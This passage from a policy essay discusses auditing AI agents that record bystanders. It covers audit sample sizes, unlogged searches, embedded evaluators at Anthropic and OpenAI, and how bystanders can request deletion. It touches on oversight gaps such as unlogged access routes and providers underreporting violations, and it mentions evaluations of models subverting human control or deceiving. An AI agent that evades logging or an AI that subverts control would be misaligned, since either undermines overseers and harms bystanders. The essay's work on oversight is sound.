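| 1 in 10 | 29 | 2.4 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 25,000 hours |

If she checks 299 events and finds no violations, she can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1%. For a provider whose agents handle a billion events, that could still mean almost ten million violations. The last row shows the leak rate an agent would need to keep its yearly risk of exposing Tom at 5%. Confirming that rate by hand would take one person more than ten years, so a provider that promises it needs automated tests.

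The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every violation. If she misses half of them, she needs 598 events instead of 299. The formula also assumes that violations are spread across users. One FBI analyst's mistakes more than tripled the violation rate in a sample of searches, so an auditor should sample events from many users.

Even a good random sample of searches will almost certainly miss the man who asks his agent to trace his ex-partner, because his search may be one among millions. The auditor should take a second sample from the riskiest searches, such as broad searches about one person, and report its results separately.

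### Searches missing from the log

Suppose an agent logs only 90% of its searches, and 98.66% of the logged ones follow the rules, the rate the FBI reached in the year after the 2024 reforms. Of 10,000 searches, 9,000 are in the log, and about 8,879 of those are compliant. Nobody knows whether the other 1,000 are, so the true compliance rate could be anywhere from 88.8%, if all of them broke the rules, to 98.8%, if none did.

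Checking more of the logged searches wouldn't narrow that range, because its width equals the share of searches missing from the log. The auditor may not know that share either. The FBI, for example, can't reconstruct how often its staff used the participants filter.

The best protection is to make logging unavoidable by having the program that controls access to the store withhold each record until it has written the log entry. An auditor can then compare the number of records released with the number logged. She can also plant invented records and try to reach them by every route she can think of, such as typing a name, clicking on a face or sending a second agent. If 299 randomly varied test searches by one route all appear in the log, she can be fairly confident that less than 1% of searches by that route go unlogged. These tests don't cover routes she didn't try, so providers could pay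 outsiders who find an unlogged route, as many software companies already do for security flaws.

### Who should check

Ruth should be able to read her own agent's log, because she may notice a mistake that a stranger would miss. But she often benefits from the agent's violations and may not take a bystander's side. *I would have to evaluate their objections* (Cobb, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021) reports on focus groups with 21 people and a survey of 386 American adults about other people's smart-home devices. Some owners were unwilling to accommodate other people's wishes. Others expected the person to first name a specific worry that the owner accepted as valid. If Ruth were the only auditor, Nora would have to explain to her host why a transcript about her divorce was a problem.

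The provider can use software to check every event without showing the data to anyone new. But it also decides what counts as a violation, and it benefits commercially from a low count. Even an honest provider can be slow to notice problems. Anthropic took 72 days to notice its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police.

Regulators are more independent and can impose fines. Hamburg's regulator learned a lot by taking one pair of glasses apart, but an agent's behaviour can change with every software update, and no authority can repeat that work each time. Continuous checking needs someone inside the company who is independent of it.

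### Evaluators inside AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let such people in. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, were getting access similar to an employee's. Six of them work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

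METR had already been working at Anthropic since August, studying how much AI speeds up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people just over eleven weeks. It included about fifteen interviews, and Anthropic did not pay for it. The resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gives METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the redactions and explain which findings depended on the missing material.

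Redaction might harm bystanders less. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers move faster, and a count of the strangers' pictures an agent kept too long would hardly help them do so. A contract for a privacy audit could therefore bar the provider from redacting violation counts.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms are more restrictive than Anthropic's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models and selected documents. OpenAI decides whether Transluce can see more, and OpenAI can request redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation will receive the full report.

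Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused. Privacy auditors should also have the right to disclose refusals, so that readers can judge how much an auditor was able to see.

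Both arrangements have critics. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that they lack the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Gyges (2026) answers "No" in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, partly because some METR staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, as METR discloses. The more serious objection is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Anthropic compares its evaluators to resident bank examiners, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. For bystander data, a regulator should be able to require the audit and stop the provider from dismissing an auditor over an unwelcome finding.

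Who should pay for these assessments is also unsettled. METR and Transluce take no money for them, while Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what such evaluators may see or how they should report. The company aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support them.

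The stated aims of these assessments don't include data about bystanders. OpenAI's first round concerns the alignment and safeguards of models during training and internal use. The four areas in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) all concern whether models subvert human control, and Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic says the purpose is to share evidence about the risks of building its models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that evaluators should verify "adherence to safety practices and commitments", which could be stretched to cover a promise to delete strangers' pictures, though nobody has announced that it does.

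Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and report publicly. This method would transfer well to claims about bystanders' data. A provider could claim that it keeps nothing made from a bystander's words for more than two days without a recorded reason, and an assessor could test that with invented messages. The claim needs to be this specific because an assessor could not test a promise to "respect everyone's privacy".

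### What bystanders can do now

An auditor can find patterns, but only Tom knows that he told nobody except Ruth about his scan. He may have a legal right to see the data, object to its use or have it deleted, but he can't exercise that right until he learns that an agent was involved.

People who write to Ruth are the easiest to inform. Her email signature and the office's contact page could state that an agent reads the mailbox, name the provider and link to a form. An automatic reply would reach the bookkeeper only after she had sent her accusation. The courier sees no such notice on a pair of glasses, and even if he notices the light, he may not know who made them. He needs one public address that forwards a request to every provider.

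No such service appears in the evidence on existing devices. Researchers have built systems that respond to bystanders, but only during the recording. Al Aaraj and Markopoulou describe one called Cardea, in which people register their faces and privacy preferences in advance, and the camera recognises them and applies their choices. To use it, even the people most worried about face recognition have to join a central database of faces. Another system, BystandAR, infers consent from the wearer's gaze and voice, so a stranger who stops to give her directions could lose his protection. Al Aaraj and Markopoulou's own signals need no faceprint, but the courier can't use them the next day to ask what happened to his picture.

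### Finding the courier without his face

Tom and the bookkeeper can prove who they are by replying from the address they wrote from. The provider then searches for records labelled with that address. The courier has no account, and any records of him are unlabelled. If he sends the provider a photograph of himself, it would have to build the recognition system he was afraid of and compare his face with every stored face, including those of thousands of people who made no request.

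European law doesn't require a company to gather extra data to identify people who ask about their records, but those people may supply details that let the company find them. The courier can say that he left the clinic on Tuesday at about 8:40, and few glasses will have been there. A central search by time and place has its own danger, though, because it requires the provider to know where all its users were. It works like the search in which Google had to hand over data on phones near a robbed credit union. The provider should instead send the request to users' devices and let each one check its own records and delete any match. Copies on the provider's servers would need a record number that the device can use to delete them.

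The glasses could also broadcast a random number by short-range radio whenever they record, and nearby phones could save it. Contact-tracing apps exchanged random numbers similarly during the Covid pandemic. The courier would later submit the number, and the provider could find the recording without learning his name or seeing his face. This would need a common standard and a phone set up to receive the numbers. The phone of the woman next to him would receive the same number, so the number would prove that he was nearby but not that he was the man in the picture.

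### When the wrong person asks

Such weak proof is usually enough for deletion but not for access. Suppose the boy's father, who has moved out, asks for everything the glasses recorded about his son. He can prove that he is the boy's parent, but he could learn from the answer that the boy is sleeping at his grandmother's, which is dangerous if the family is hiding from him. Or suppose the contractor asks what Ruth's agent holds about him. A full answer would include the bookkeeper's accusation and probably reveal who made it.

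The provider should therefore show people only what they wrote themselves, unless it can establish that showing more won't expose anybody else. An independent reviewer could check the remaining records for them and confirm that the provider has corrected or deleted what it should. The person who complains has to trust the reviewer, which is unsatisfying, but the bookkeeper would lose more from full disclosure than the contractor loses from a limited answer.

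When someone asks only for deletion, the provider can give the same reply whether or not it found anything, for example that no data from the place and time in the request remains in use. This prevents a stalker from using a deletion request to learn whether a woman was at a clinic.

People can also misuse deletion. An attacker might ask a provider to erase a recording of the attack. The agent should lose access to the record at once, but the provider should keep it sealed for 30 days in case the victim or a court asks for it. The provider can tell Ruth that it removed something at a bystander's request without saying whose. If the missing item is Tom's chat message, she will probably guess, and since she is his manager, that may discourage him from asking. Keeping messages only briefly protects him better, because he doesn't have to ask for deletion.

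### A minimum for providers

A provider whose agents have persistent perception should at least keep automatic logs, let an outsider sample them, publish the violations found, and answer bystanders.

Logs are cheap to store. An agent that writes 1,000 entries a day of 200 bytes each produces 73 megabytes a year, about as much as a short video. The main expense is rebuilding software that lets parts of the agent read the store directly. The main risk is that an employer or a thief misuses the logs.

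Outside sampling costs more. At five minutes per event, METR's two and a half people could have checked about 13,200 events in their eleven weeks. Finding no violations would show with 95% confidence that they occur in fewer than about 1 in 4,400 events. A large provider can afford an audit of this size every year, while a small one could start with 299 events. The auditor, not the provider, has to draw the sample.

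Each check may show an auditor somebody's medical appointment. She should start from the log entry, then view the content with names masked, and open the full record only if she can't decide without it. For data stored only on a user's laptop, she needs that user's permission, and users who agree may be more careful than those who refuse. Test agents given data about invented bystanders avoid both problems, though they won't behave exactly as agents do in real homes and offices.

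Published counts are easy to manipulate, because a provider can report fewer violations by checking fewer events. A provider that checks 3,000 events and finds 12 violations has a measured rate of 0.4%. One that checks only 20 and finds none looks better, but its true rate could be almost 14%, since even at that rate, 20 checks would find nothing about one time in twenty. Each report should therefore give the number of events, how many the auditor checked and how she chose them, the violations of each rule, and any searches known to be missing from the log. It should also explain any change in how the provider counts. Regulators should punish concealment more heavily than a high count, or providers will have a reason to check less thoroughly.

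Handling bystanders' requests could become expensive if campaigners or pranksters sent thousands of them. Because devices can handle deletion by time and place automatically, the provider can reserve its staff for access requests and complaints. It should limit the area and period each request can cover, so that nobody can delete a whole city's records for a day. It shouldn't charge a fee or ask for an identity document when the courier only wants a picture deleted, since he would then have to give the provider more data than it already had.

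All four measures require a provider. If Ruth runs a freely available model on her own computer, no company holds her log or receives complaints about her agent. The makers of the software can build in the log and the two-day limit, but she can remove both. Tom would then have to ask Ruth, or complain to her employer or a regulator.
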